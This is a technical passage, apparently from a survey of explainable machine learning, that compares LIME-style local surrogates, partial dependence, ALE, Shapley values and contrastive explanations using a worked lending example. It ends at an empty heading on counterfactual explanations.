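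With k = 5, the factor is about 4.8 at σ = 1, 1.9 at σ = 2 and 1.3 at σ = 3. If a surrogate for a yes-or-no decision has a fidelity error of 0.02 at σ = 2, the model's decision differs in at most 3.8% of the matching cases.

A relevance error of 0 does not guarantee a low fidelity error. Suppose each feature in the product model is either high (1) or low (−1), and an applicant is high on both. The model and the surrogate 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 both give her a score of 1. The surrogate gives 1 only to people who are high on both features, and the model gives them 1 too, so the surrogate's relevance error is 0. But the surrogate gives −1 to people who are low on both features, while the model gives them 1, and its fidelity error at σ = 1 is 0.17. A method that minimises fidelity error may therefore reject an explanation that would have given the applicant exactly the information she needed.

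### Testing relevance on 16 datasets

Koriche and colleagues compared their methods with LIME on 16 public datasets, eight with yes-or-no decisions and eight with numerical outputs. They trained a neural network on each dataset and explained its outputs for ten randomly chosen cases, with k = 5 and σ = 1. Every method received the same 5,000 altered inputs per case. Their exact method searches among surrogates without point error for the combination of features with the lowest fidelity error, and stops after two minutes.

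LIME had a higher relevance error than the exact method on 15 of the 16 datasets, and the two tied on the other, which concerns medical charges. The median ratio of LIME's error to the exact method's was 1.3. Six of the datasets show the pattern.

| Dataset | Fidelity error, exact | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, exact | Relevance error, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
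| COMPAS | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| Adult (census) | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| Nomao | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| California housing | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Medical charges | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

On COMPAS, the census data, Nomao and California housing, LIME had the lower fidelity error but the higher relevance error. Someone choosing a method by fidelity error alone would pick LIME, even though its surrogate is less reliable about the cases it treats as equivalent.

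The results varied a lot between cases, so the figures for a single dataset are uncertain. On COMPAS, for example, the standard deviation of LIME's relevance error was 0.239, larger than the average. The overall direction is much clearer, since LIME did worse on all 15 untied datasets. The chance of that would be about 1 in 33,000 if the two methods were equally good. The name "exact" also needs some qualification, because on the six datasets with the most features, the method proved that it had found the best surrogate in only 2 of 60 cases before time ran out.

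Koriche and colleagues attribute LIME's higher relevance error to its point error. LIME did not reproduce f(x) in any of the 160 cases. In 7 of the 80 yes-or-no cases, it missed by more than 1, half the distance between the two decisions. Its advantage in fidelity error grew with its point error (correlation 0.92). More samples did not help. On the four datasets used to test this, the exact method had a lower relevance error with 100 samples than LIME had with 100,000.

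A lender could remove LIME's point error by changing the surrogate's constant, but this would not reduce its relevance error. The change would add the same amount to g(z) and g(x), so the same inputs would still match. The exact method's advantage must therefore come from its weights, which differ because g has to reproduce f(x) during fitting. Correcting the constant after fitting does not change the weights.

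LIME's results also show that the bound can fail when its assumptions don't hold. On a dataset about responses to cancer drugs, LIME's relevance error was 5.22 times its fidelity error, above the bound's factor of 4.79. For the exact method, the ratio never exceeded 1.90 on any dataset, so the bound is very loose. On the credit data, the bound allows a relevance error of up to 0.51, but the measured error was 0.007.

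That figure is also much better than the constant surrogate could achieve. Every input matches x under a constant, so its relevance error equals its fidelity error. That error must be at least about 0.107, the lowest fidelity error possible on this dataset, which the exact method achieved. Knowing the features in the explanation therefore reduced the share of different decisions from at least about 11% to less than 1%.

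Koriche and colleagues left MAPLE out of the relevance comparison because it does not limit the number of weights. On the medical data, MAPLE returned only a constant, with a fidelity error of 0.013 instead of 0.001. A standard method can thus produce a constant surrogate, so this counterexample is not only theoretical.

### Informative explanations

Fidelity and relevance error both measure how well an explanation fits f. A reader who cannot query f may also ask how much the explanation narrows down what f could be. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) starts with the set of functions the reader thinks f might be. When the reader learns f(x), the set shrinks to the functions with that output at x. The explanation then removes every function that would have received a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation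 informative if this second step lowers the complexity of the set.

They measure complexity by how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. Draw n random inputs x₁, …, xₙ, and flip a coin for each to get a label sᵢ of 1 or −1. The Rademacher complexity of the set is

E[the highest value of (1/n) Σ sᵢ · h(xᵢ) that any function h in the set achieves]

A set with only one function has a complexity of 0, because the coin flips agree with the function as often as they disagree. The set of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1 has a complexity of 1, because some function in it can come as close as we like to any set of labels.

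An explanation must do more than rule out some functions. A decision tree is flat except at its splits, so its slope is zero at almost every input. Reporting a slope of zero at x rules out the few trees that split exactly there, but the remaining trees can still fit random labels just as well. An explanation that only repeats f(x), as the constant surrogate does, rules out no functions.

The slopes at x are highly informative if the reader knows that f is linear, because only one linear function has those slopes and that output at x, but they are not informative if f could be any differentiable function. To prove this, Günther and colleagues take a function that fits the random labels well and change it only in a tiny region around x, so that its slopes at x match those in the explanation. The random inputs almost certainly lie outside this region, so the fit to the labels stays the same.

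The result also holds for functions that stay very close to a straight line. Suppose the lender adds a small ripple, 0.001 · sin(10,000 · (x1 − 0.5)), to the product model. No score changes by more than 0.001, but the slope with respect to x1 at the applicant's position rises from 0.8 to 10.8. A linear surrogate fitted over noise of 0.1 would still give x1 a weight of 0.8, because the ripple averages out. A small change to the model can therefore affect the slope at a single point more than the weight of a surrogate with a wider neighbourhood.

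### What makes an explanation informative again

Slopes become informative if the reader also knows that they are limited in size and cannot change too quickly. Limiting their size alone is not enough, because a function could still change direction immediately after x. If the slopes change by at most β times the distance moved, f differs from its tangent at x by at most ½β times the square of that distance.

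In the product model, β is 1. Suppose the applicant knows this and the slopes of 0.8 and 0.5, and wants to predict her score with features of 0.6 and 0.9. The straight line gives 0.53, and the squared distance from her current features is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, so her new score must be between 0.52 and 0.54. It is 0.54. Without a limit on β, any score from −1 to 1 would be consistent with the slopes.

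Günther and colleagues prove a similar result for polynomials with limited degrees and coefficients. They also show that extra information in the explanation can replace prior knowledge about f. For example, the lender could guarantee that within a distance r of x, explanations change by at most δ times the distance between the inputs. If the reader also knows that the slopes are limited in size, this guarantee makes the explanations informative. The guarantee is a much stronger requirement than the stability metric, which averages the changes and could miss a sudden jump.

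The same pattern holds for other explanations. Shapley values, for example, are informative for trees of limited depth but not when the depth is unrestricted. The paper concludes that local explanations in their current form are hard to defend for auditing or regulation unless the developer can assert that the model is simple or the explanations are locally stable.

### Objections

One objection is that a local explanation should give the reason for one decision, and nobody expects to reconstruct f from it. Günther and colleagues reply that these methods compute explanations by testing f at other inputs. The model's behaviour there affects the explanation, so the explanation should narrow down what that behaviour could be. They also want to judge whole methods, which requires comparing explanations across inputs. This is a good reply for surrogates, because the applicant uses the weights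 to predict what would happen if her features changed.

Another problem is choosing which functions to consider possible before seeing the explanation. Few lenders have models that could be just any differentiable function, and an engineer who trained the model knows much more about it than an applicant does, so the same explanation may be informative to one and useless to the other. It seems right that informativeness depends on the reader, but then the negative results apply only to readers with very little prior knowledge. They don't show that LIME is uninformative about the networks people actually train.

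The definition is also binary, so an explanation counts as informative even if it lowers the complexity only very slightly. Slopes are informative for every finite β, but when β is very large they predict almost nothing a short distance away. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that practical conclusions will require a measure of how much information an explanation contains. They add that researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature, so limiting β need not mean using a trivial model.

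They leave out human readers on the grounds that no way of presenting an explanation can add information it lacks. On their view, informativeness is necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient. A surrogate with 54 weights could be informative and still confuse the applicant.

### Surrogates with a stated neighbourhood and error

A lender could answer some of these criticisms by telling the applicant not only the weights but also how much it varied her features and how closely the surrogate matched the model's scores. Whether this makes the explanation informative depends on the kind of error the lender reports.

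The theorems about anchors suggest why. An anchor is an if-then rule that covers x, and its precision is the share of the cases it covers that get the same decision as x. Günther and colleagues prove that a rule with a precision of 1 is informative even if f could be a tree of any depth, because it fixes the decision for every input it covers. A rule with a precision of 0.98 is not informative in that setting, because a deep enough tree can isolate each of the random inputs in its own tiny leaf and fit any labels there while the rule's precision stays at 0.98.

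An average error has the same limitation. A differentiable function can follow the surrogate almost everywhere but have a narrow spike at each random input. If the spikes are narrow enough, they hardly affect the fidelity error, and small adjustments elsewhere can cancel this effect. A surrogate with a small but non-zero fidelity error is therefore generally still uninformative, in the formal sense, for a reader who thinks that f could be any differentiable function.

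A surrogate with a known maximum error is informative even without any assumption about how smooth f is. The applicant's surrogate, for example, is never wrong by more than 0.01 if both of her features stay within 0.1 of their current values. A reader who knows this can rule out every function that differs from the surrogate by more than that in this region, including those with spikes.

The formal definition seems too strict about averages, though. If the fidelity error is 0.0001, the surrogate is wrong by 0.05 or more on at most 0.0001/0.05² = 4% of the neighbourhood. An applicant could reasonably act on that, just as she could on a rule that holds in 98% of cases. Rademacher complexity does not capture this kind of information, because a function with rare exceptions can still fit any finite set of labels.

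Average errors are also much easier to obtain, because a lender can always test a surrogate on new altered inputs. Han and colleagues point out that implementations of LIME do not appear to hold back samples for this purpose, so a surrogate can overfit a small sample without anyone noticing. If the lender tests 3,000 new neighbours and no error exceeds 0.05, it can be 95% confident that larger errors affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 neighbours.

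No number of such tests can establish the maximum error, because an untested input might be an exception. To guarantee a maximum, the lender has to know something about f itself, such as how quickly its slopes can change. If the lender treats f purely as a black box, as LIME does, it can only make claims about most of the neighbourhood.

Any reported error is also only as trustworthy as the lender. A model's owner can arrange for its surrogates to be misleading, and Bhattacharjee found that outsiders may struggle to detect this.

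## Additive attributions and partial dependence

The lender could also answer the applicant without fitting a surrogate. It could show her a partial dependence plot, which shows how the average score changes with x1. Or it could give her numbers that divide her score between x1 and x2, usually Shapley values. Both come from averaging f over some of its features.

### Partial dependence

Friedman introduced partial dependence in 2001. Split the features into a set S that interests the reader and a set C that contains the rest. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) defines the partial dependence of f on S as the average output when S has given values and C varies over its own distribution:

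PD(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_C)]

To estimate this for an x1 of 0.5, the lender takes its records of past applicants, changes every x1 to 0.5, leaves the other features alone and averages the scores that f gives to the altered records. Repeating this for other values of x1 traces out the curve. *How Much Can We See?* (2019) points out that if S contains every feature, PD is f itself, because no features are left to average over, and if S is empty, PD is the average prediction.

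In the product model, PD(x1) = x1 · E[X2] = 0, because x2 is zero on average. The curves for x1 and x2 are both flat at 0, so an applicant who saw both plots would conclude that neither feature matters.

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* warns that the average can mislead when features interact, and proposes drawing a separate curve for each case, called its individual conditional expectation. Our applicant's curve is 0.8·x1, which reaches the approval threshold when x1 is 0.625. The curve for someone with an x2 of −0.8 falls as steeply as our applicant's rises, and these lines cancel when averaged across the population.

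### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among the players who earned it together. To explain a prediction, we treat the features as players and let v(S) be the average score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest vary. This v(S) is the partial dependence on S, evaluated at her values. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(d − |S| − 1)!/d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

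where d is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. If the lender revealed the applicant's features one at a time, φᵢ would be the change in the expected score on revealing feature i, averaged over every possible order.

The lender can reveal x1 and x2 in either order. The first feature revealed leaves the average score at 0, and the second raises it to 0.4. Each feature therefore contributes 0 in one order and 0.4 in the other, so both Shapley values are 0.2. They add up to 0.4, the difference between her score and the average score of 0.

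The local surrogate has weights of 0.8 and 0.5, neither of which matches the attribution of 0.2 that each feature gets. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that for any product of d independent features with mean zero, every feature gets f(x)/d, even if one value is much larger than the others. An applicant at (−0.5, −0.8) also scores 0.4 and gets 0.2 for each feature, although raising either feature would lower her score.

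### Additive models as surrogates

The surrogate definition excludes additive explanations only when they are plain lists of Shapley values. It still covers an additive model fitted to f and a linear model built from a list of Shapley values, both of which can also be called additive explanations.

An additive model is a sum of curves, one for each feature:

g(x) = c + g₁(x1) + g₂(x2) + …

Statisticians call a model that adds up one curve per feature a generalized additive model, or GAM. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) note that researchers often consider GAMs interpretable because they can plot each curve separately. If G includes GAMs, a GAM fitted to f is a surrogate like any other.

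An additive surrogate can improve on a linear one when f is curved in an individual feature. If the lender's score were x1² + x2, an additive surrogate could copy it exactly for every applicant, but a linear one could not. Allowing curves doesn't help with the product model. Near our applicant, the linear surrogate's only error is d1·d2, the product of the two changes, and no sum of separate curves can reduce that error when the changes are independent and zero on average.

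### A Shapley list as a model

Under the strict form of the definition, g must take the same inputs as f. A list of Shapley values is not a function from inputs to outputs, so it is not an explanation in this strict sense. If the applicant asks what she would score at (0.6, 0.9), the lender cannot answer from the values 0.2 and 0.2 and would have to compute a new list, 0.27 and 0.27.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, get around this by changing the inputs. They define an explanation model as "any interpretable approximation of the original model", and their method, SHAP, treats an attribution as the weights of a linear model:

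g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_d z′_d

Each z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is missing. A present feature has the applicant's value, and a missing one varies over the population. The function g then approximates v, which takes the same lists of ones and zeros as g.

On this reading, we can check the predictions that the applicant's Shapley values give. The table compares these predictions with those of the linear model that has the lowest average squared error over the four lists.

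| Features present | Average score, v | Shapley model | Best linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| x1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The Shapley model predicts 0.2 when only one feature is present, but the true average is 0. Its mean squared error is 0.02, twice that of the best linear fit, which has the same weights but a different constant. However, the Shapley model has no point error, while the best linear fit misses the applicant's score by 0.1.

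Lundberg and Lee require this match at x, which they call local accuracy, along with two other conditions, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that a feature absent from the original input has an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if f changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its attribution does not fall. Lundberg and Lee prove that, for a given way of filling in missing features, only the Shapley values meet all three conditions.

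Their theorem selects one of the additive explanations but doesn't show that an explanation should be additive. Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022), in *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*, use a surrogate that also contains interaction terms and report that it has the same desirable properties. For our applicant, their formula reduces to 0.4 · min(z′₁, z′₂), which reproduces all four averages in the table. Including every interaction takes 2^d parameters, so they usually limit the number of features in each interaction. A limit of two takes d(d + 1)/2 parameters, or 55 for ten features.

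### KernelSHAP and its neighbourhood

Lundberg and Lee also show that a weighted regression can compute the Shapley values. KernelSHAP, their version of LIME, fits g to v with this weight on each list that has s features present:

(d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)]

Here C(d, s) is the number of lists of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and full lists, which forces g to match v at both. For the applicant, this fixes the constant at 0 and makes φ₁ and φ₂ add up to 0.4. The two remaining lists each have a weight of 0.5 and a true average of 0, so KernelSHAP minimises 0.5·φ₁² + 0.5·φ₂² subject to that sum, which gives φ₁ = φ₂ = 0.2. On this reading, Shapley values are the coefficients of a fitted surrogate, with presence lists as the neighbourhood.

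But the neighbourhood isn't local in LIME's sense. LIME's kernel gives a list less weight the more features it lacks. Here, with ten features, a list with one feature present has a weight of 0.1, the same as a list with nine and 70 times the weight of a list with five.

This may explain an apparent conflict in the literature. Han and colleagues count KernelSHAP among the methods that approximate f locally, while Bordt and von Luxburg conclude that Shapley values do not approximate any function locally. They point out that Shapley values depend on the applicant's own feature values but not on how f behaves around them. Replacing x2 with a random applicant's x2 usually moves the input a long way, so f's behavior near the applicant hardly affects the calculation. The small ripple from the previous section greatly changed the slope at the applicant's position, but it would change her Shapley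 values by less than 0.001. KernelSHAP does approximate a function, v, but approximating v accurately does not guarantee an accurate prediction of how f changes when x1 rises by 0.1.

### Partial dependence as an additive approximation

A partial dependence curve is a function of the inputs, so the lender can compare it with f directly. It sometimes gives the best match to f, even though it isn't fitted for that purpose.

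Suppose first that f is additive, with f(x) = f₁(x1) + f₂(x2). Averaging out x2 leaves f₁(x1) plus a constant, so the partial dependence plot for x1 shows the exact shape of f₁. *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (2026) considers this case, in which part of f is a known function of some features and the rest is an unknown function of the others.

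If f isn't additive but the features are independent, the curve for x1 is still the best approximation of f by any function of x1 alone, measured by squared error. *Analyzing CART* (2019) uses this fact to study decision trees. The same holds for all the curves together. Subtract the average score c from each curve and add the results:

g(x) = c + [PD(x1) − c] + [PD(x2) − c] + …

The residual f − g averages to zero at every value of x1, and likewise for every other feature. Adjusting any single curve therefore cannot reduce the squared error, so g is the best additive approximation to f over the population.

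The flat curves for the product model are therefore correct for the whole population, where the constant 0 is the best additive surrogate as well as the best linear one. If the lender instead averages over applicants close to ours, with independent noise around her features, the curves are 0.8·x1 and 0.5·x2 and the average score is 0.4. The formula then gives the local surrogate from the earlier sections, so the same construction produces both surrogates and only the neighbourhood differs.

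The curves also depend on who applies. *Function Trees* (2024) notes that averaging over the data mixes the properties of f with those of the data distribution. If the lender began attracting only applicants whose x2 values were spread evenly from 0 to 1, PD(x1) would become 0.5·x1 even though f had not changed.

### From Shapley values to additive models and back

Bordt and von Luxburg connect the two kinds of explanation by splitting f into parts, a procedure called functional decomposition. One part is a constant, some depend on a single feature, some on a pair, and so on up to all d features:

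f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

With independent features, the single-feature parts are the centred partial dependence curves, as *High Dimensional Model Representation as a Glass Box in Supervised Machine Learning* (2018) also notes. The Shapley value of feature i is then

φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ Σ fᵢⱼ + ⅓ Σ fᵢⱼₖ + …

Each feature gets its own part plus an equal share of every interaction it belongs to. The product model consists of a single interaction, worth 0.4 for our applicant, so each feature gets 0.2. An additive model with no interaction could also produce a list of 0.2 and 0.2, so the applicant can't tell from her list which kind of model produced it.

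The parts of a Shapley value can also cancel. Suppose the score were x1·x2 − 0.4·x1. At (0.5, 0.8), x1 contributes −0.2 on its own and 0.2 as its half of the interaction, so its Shapley value is 0. Raising x1 by 0.1 would still raise the score by 0.04.

If f has no interactions, φᵢ is the value of feature i's curve. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that Shapley values recover such a model exactly, and they tested this by training a GAM on travel data and applying KernelSHAP to the model. For the feature they plotted, the Shapley values fell almost exactly on the model's true curve, which has abrupt steps. For the product model, the same plot shows a cloud of points. Among applicants with an x1 of 0.5, the Shapley value of x1 ranges from −0.25 to 0.25 depending on x2, and averages 0.

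To separate these effects, Bordt and von Luxburg define n-Shapley values, which also list interactions among up to n features. With n = 1 they are the ordinary Shapley values, and with n = d they reproduce the whole decomposition. For our applicant, n = 2 gives 0 for x1, 0 for x2 and 0.4 for the pair. This describes the product model better than the ordinary Shapley values of 0.2 and 0.2, but the lists grow quickly with n. High-order interactions are also hard to estimate. In a test with an artificial checkerboard function, up to a million samples were enough to estimate an interaction among three features precisely, but not one among seven. With too few samples, the estimates included single-feature effects that did not exist.

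They also measured how much interaction common classifiers use on four datasets. GAMs without interactions were fairly accurate, though on the more complex data some model with interactions usually did slightly better. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar past cases, relied heavily on interactions but tended to be less accurate than the GAM. One can explain a nearest-neighbour decision by showing those cases, so a model that is far from additive is not always hard to explain.

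Conversely, any way of splitting f into such parts defines a v, and therefore a set of Shapley values. The lender could fill in missing features with 1, the top of the scale, instead of averaging over the population. Then v is 1 with no features present, 0.5 with x1, 0.8 with x2 and 0.4 with both. The Shapley values are −0.45 for x1 and −0.15 for x2, which add up to −0.6, the applicant's score minus a perfect score. We can now see that x1 is her weaker feature, which we couldn't see when both values were 0.2. Both sets of values satisfy the uniqueness theorem, because the theorem takes v as given.

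### Correlated features

So far the features have been independent, which is unlikely for income and debt. Suppose half of all applicants have an x2 equal to their x1, and the other half have independent features. The average score is now 1/6, and applicants with a high x1 tend to have a high x2.

The partial dependence curves are still flat at 0, because the method combines each x1 with every applicant's x2. They no longer give the best additive approximation. The marginal plot instead averages only over applicants who have the given x1. It gives 0.5·x1², but this includes x2's contribution. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that a marginal plot can show an effect for a feature with no predictive power if it is correlated with a feature that does have it.

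Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced accumulated local effects, or ALE, to avoid both problems. ALE averages changes in the score instead of scores:

ALE(x1) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x1 | x1 = z] dz − constant

The integral runs over z from the lowest observed x1 to the value in question. *Interpret-able feedback for AutoML systems* (2021) explains that the slope is usually computed as a difference between two predictions across a small interval. The average at each z uses only the applicants whose x1 equals z. For this population, the average slope at z is 0.5·z, and the curve is 0.25·x1² minus a constant.

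The table adds up the centred curves from each method, together with the average score, and measures the fidelity error over the correlated population.

| Method | Additive approximation | Fidelity error |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0.167 | 0.128 |
| Marginal plots | 0.5·(x1² + x2²) − 0.167 | 0.106 |
| ALE | 0.25·(x1² + x2²) | 0.100 |
| Best possible | 0.33·(x1² + x2²) − 0.056 | 0.098 |

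ALE comes close to the best additive surrogate here, although it isn't fitted to minimise the error either.

Partial dependence can also require f to score applicants who could not exist. If x1 and x2 never differed by more than 0.1 in the data, the method would still use f's score at (0.9, −0.9). Apley calls this a serious pitfall, because nothing in the training data shows whether f's output there is sensible.

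Computing Shapley values involves the same choice. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) by conditioning on the known features, which uses only realistic combinations, but KernelSHAP approximates it by treating the features as independent. Under the correlation above, KernelSHAP gives our applicant 0.12 for each feature. The conditional definition gives 0.02 for x1 and 0.21 for x2, because the expected score given only x1 = 0.5 is slightly below average.

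Kumar and colleagues describe the choice as a catch-22. The conditional version can credit a feature that f ignores. If the score were x2, for example, this version would give x1 an attribution of 0.125. Some researchers welcome this because it can expose a proxy for a protected characteristic, while others regard it as a paradox. KernelSHAP would correctly give x1 zero, but it evaluates f on unrealistic inputs, which a dishonest lender can exploit. Kumar and colleagues cite an attack in which a model discriminates against real applicants but behaves fairly on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP generates.

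The conditional version also depends on how the lender lists the features. If the features are again independent but the lender stores x2 twice, Kumar and colleagues' formulas raise x1's attribution from 0.20 to 0.27 and give each copy of x2 0.07. The applicant and her score are the same, but x1 now looks four times as important as either copy. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) studies the related problem of explanations that change with how a feature such as age is represented.

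Global importance scores have the same difficulties. According to *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025), one common Shapley-based measure gives a feature zero importance only if it is independent of both the outcome and every other feature. In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) add that conditional versions can substantially understate the importance of correlated features, and they propose a measure based on ALE instead.

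### Predicting changes from an attribution

A feature can have a positive attribution even when raising its value would lower the score, although people often take a positive attribution to mean that the score would rise. Kumar and colleagues give a simple example, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At x = 1 the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the feature's Shapley value is 2. But f is at its maximum there, so any change to x would lower the output.

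Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, generalise this to every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output. It is linear if, when f is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. For such methods, they prove that someone who sees only the attributions may do no better than random guessing at whether f rises or falls near x, or whether it responds to a feature at all.

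With a single feature, the attribution is f(x) minus the average of f, so we can give f any shape near x and then raise or lower it far away to get whatever attribution we like. The proof requires a class of models rich enough to allow this, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that reasonably complex neural networks are. It also requires some of the population to lie outside the region near x.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it matters less to a lender that knows its model is close to additive. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, both for a distribution of polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets. They regard the gradient as more reliable for very small changes and recommend querying f repeatedly for larger ones. Our applicant could learn more from two queries, at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.9), than from her Shapley values. The scores are 0.48 and 0.45,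 so improving x1 would help her more.

Kumar and colleagues also question the axiom behind additive attributions. Without this axiom, a method could give every feature that affects the output an equal share, which would tell the reader almost nothing about a linear model. They argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative about a product of features. Lundberg and Lee report user studies in which SHAP matched human intuition better than other methods. But in one study that Kumar and colleagues cite, many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP showed and still relied on it to judge whether a model was ready to use. Another found no evidence that SHAP helped people assess whether predictions were correct.

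### Features that guarantee the output

Researchers who define explanations by logic also criticize Shapley values. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that a feature relevant to the prediction can have a Shapley value of 0 while an irrelevant feature has a non-zero one. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) illustrates this with a model that has two yes-or-no features.

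| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the case in the bottom row, feature 1 alone determines the output, because the output is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. But feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0, while feature 2 has 0.25. If we reveal feature 1 first, the average output rises from 0.75 to 1, and if we reveal it second, the average falls from 1.25 to 1, so the two changes cancel.

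Both numbers are correct averages. They are misleading only to someone who wants to know which feature guarantees the output, as an applicant might well want to. Our applicant's Shapley values are equal, but her x1 of 0.5 all but guarantees a refusal, because she could reach the threshold only with an x2 of exactly 1. With her x2 of 0.8, an x1 of 0.625 would be enough for approval.

Létoffé and colleagues want to keep the Shapley formula but replace v with a function based on this logical definition of explanation. Suppose a set of features is worth 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. In the example above, feature 1 would then get an attribution of 1 and feature 2 an attribution of 0. These attributions would no longer approximate the model's outputs, so they would lose the link to surrogates that Lundberg and Lee established.

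### Explaining an additive model

If a lender uses an additive surrogate or an additive model, the applicant can look up her value on each curve. Other questions about the same model can be surprisingly hard to answer. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) studied how much computation various explanations of GAMs require in *Additive Models Explained*.

For an additive score, a feature's Shapley value is its curve's value for the applicant minus the curve's average. A computer can find it quickly if the curves are splines, which are smooth joined polynomials. Applying a threshold to the score, as a lender does to approve or refuse an applicant, makes the features interact, because the effect of one then depends on how close the others have brought the applicant to the threshold. Computing Shapley values for the decision is #P-complete, so no efficient method is likely to exist for all cases.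 If the curves are neural networks or ensembles of trees and the features are continuous, even the Shapley values of the score are this hard to compute.

The curves can also mislead people about which features guarantee a decision. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from FICO's home-equity credit data. A user might conclude from the plots that one feature alone ensures a positive decision, but small changes in either of two others can reverse it. Plots drawn from sampled points may also miss a narrow dip in a curve.

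Their algorithm finds the smallest set of features that is certain to preserve the decision when the others vary within a given range. For each feature, it calculates how far the score could fall if only that feature varied. Suppose an approved applicant is 0.3 above the threshold, and the possible falls are 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25. The two smallest add up to 0.15, so those features can vary freely. Adding the third would bring the total to 0.35, so the explanation consists of the two features with the largest falls. Sorting the features makes the search fast, but the method works only because the total fall is the sum of the individual falls.

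Interactions remove this advantage. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, prove that finding the smallest such set becomes as hard as for an unrestricted neural network, even if every interaction involves only a small, fixed number of features. This is because one feature may appear in several interactions, and the value that minimizes one part of the score may raise another. They give efficient methods for when few interactions overlap, or when the explanation must hold even if each interaction could use a different value of the same feature. This second condition is stricter than necessary, so the explanation may include more features than the smallest possible one. On nine benchmarks, their methods still found significantly smaller explanations than earlier algorithms, for models that were much more accurate than purely additive ones.

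## Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

A set of features that guarantees a refusal explains the decision the applicant received, but she probably wants to know why the lender refused her instead of approving her. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation and concluded that people usually want to know why P happened rather than Q, even if they mention only P. He calls Q the foil.

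### How a foil shortens the answer

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, give the example of a company that hires a woman. The full history of that decision includes her application, her degree and her experience. If we ask why the company hired her rather than rejecting her, we can leave out the application, because a rejected candidate would have applied too. If we ask why it hired her rather than another candidate with the same degree, we can also leave out the degree.

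The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) stated the rule behind this in 1990 as the Difference Condition. To explain why P rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Miller (2018) adds that people ask such questions when something surprises them, so the foil shows what they expected.

The foil can also be something that happened to someone else. Suppose our applicant, with x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.8, asks why the lender refused her but approved her neighbour, who has x1 = 0.9, x2 = 0.6 and a score of 0.54. The answer has to cite x1, because the neighbour's x2 is lower than the applicant's. Miller calls an actual contrasting case like this a "surrogate", a usage unrelated to surrogate models.

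An explanation without a stated foil can mislead because, as Jacovi and colleagues warn, readers may assume a different foil from the one it addresses. For example, the applicant's Shapley values of 0.2 and 0.2 explain why her score is 0.4 rather than the average of 0, but she wants to know why it is 0.4 rather than 0.5.

Philosophers disagree about how much the foil contributes. Dennis Temple argued that "P rather than Q" means only "P and not Q". If so, "why refused rather than approved?" adds nothing to "why refused?", because every refusal is a non-approval. Lipton replied that the two are not equivalent. In the applicant's case, explaining the contrast requires explaining only the gap between 0.4 and 0.5, not the whole score of 0.4, as a full account of the refusal would. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, describes a wider dispute in which some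 philosophers hold that all scientific explanations are contrastive and others that none are. On a third view, the dispute is merely about language.

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, accepts that contrasts are useful but denies that every explanation needs one. An applicant may only want to know which data the lender used, perhaps because she suspects a mistake. He also points out that a foil can exclude what needs explaining. If the applicant asks what she would have to change to get approval from this model, the answer will leave out the fact that the lender could have used a better model.

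### Counterfactual explanations

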